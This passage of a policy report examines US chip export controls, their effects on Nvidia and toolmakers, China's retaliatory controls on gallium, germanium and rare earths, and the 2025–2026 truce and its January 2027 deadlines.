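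Studies of actual controls give mixed results. Research by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cited by CEPA, found that the controls cut the market value of affected American suppliers by $130 billion and reduced their profits and employment. But CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* cites a 2024 study that found no effect on innovation.

The AI boom has more than made up for Nvidia's lost sales in China. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier and one and a half times the annual loss in Long's model. As long as Nvidia can sell nearly every chip TSMC makes for it, losing China does little to reduce its research funding. The loss would matter more if demand elsewhere weakened, and Nvidia would struggle to win back developers who had moved to Huawei's software.

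Toolmakers have a stronger complaint. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) finds that exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose significantly after US measures. Some of the Singaporean exports may come from American companies' factories there. The finding supports loosening the controls, but it equally supports the MATCH Act, which would make other countries adopt the same controls.

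### Rare earths, gallium and germanium

China has responded to the US controls with its own controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths, for which it is the main supplier. Gallium is used in radar and power chips, and germanium in optical fiber and infrared cameras. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in the strong magnets in electric cars, missiles and factory machinery. China refines more than 90% of rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

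| Chinese control | Start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | Apparently still in force |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | December 2024 | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Licenses for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Licenses for five more rare earths, and for foreign products containing Chinese ones | Announced October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

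China often timed these measures to follow American ones. It announced the December 2024 ban the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, and the October 2025 controls ten days after BIS issued the affiliates rule. The October controls copied the American approach of regulating goods made abroad. A foreign manufacturer could have needed a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of a product's value. China also planned to review applications case by case when the end use was making chips at 14 nm or below.

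Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of that month. The United States suspended the affiliates rule and lowered some tariffs, and China suspended the October controls for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on November 9, 2026, China extended the pause by two months while the two governments negotiated a longer deal.

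A week later, BIS published its rule on overseas data centers. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on technology or rare earths.

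China has so far held back from retaliating. Days after the summit, it extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), thinks Beijing blames the latest restrictions on divisions within the US administration and wants to preserve Xi's relationship with Trump. China also fears that retaliation could bring further controls.

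### What Washington can sustain

Mineral controls can do damage faster than chip controls. A carmaker without magnets may have to stop production within weeks, while a Chinese AI company without new chips can keep using its old ones. This gives China considerable leverage in a short dispute, and the US government has made concessions. It dropped its licensing requirement for chip design software in 2025 in return for magnets and shelved the affiliates rule. Feith complained in June 2026 that Entity List additions were on track to be the lowest in a decade.

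But the November rule and the move to list Megaspeed show that the truce hasn't stopped all new controls. The United States seems to find it easier to close loopholes in existing policy than to impose broad new restrictions, such as the affiliates rule, that would hit thousands of Chinese companies at once.

China's leverage over rare earths may also shrink as China uses it, because restricting exports encourages the United States to develop its own supply, just as American controls encourage Chinese chipmakers. In July 2025, the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for its products. The United States will remain vulnerable for some time, however, because new mines and refineries take years to build.

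If Congress writes chip controls into law through the annual defense bill, a president will have less to offer in exchange for minerals, which could make the next truce harder to reach. Major suspensions on both sides under the current truce end on January 10.
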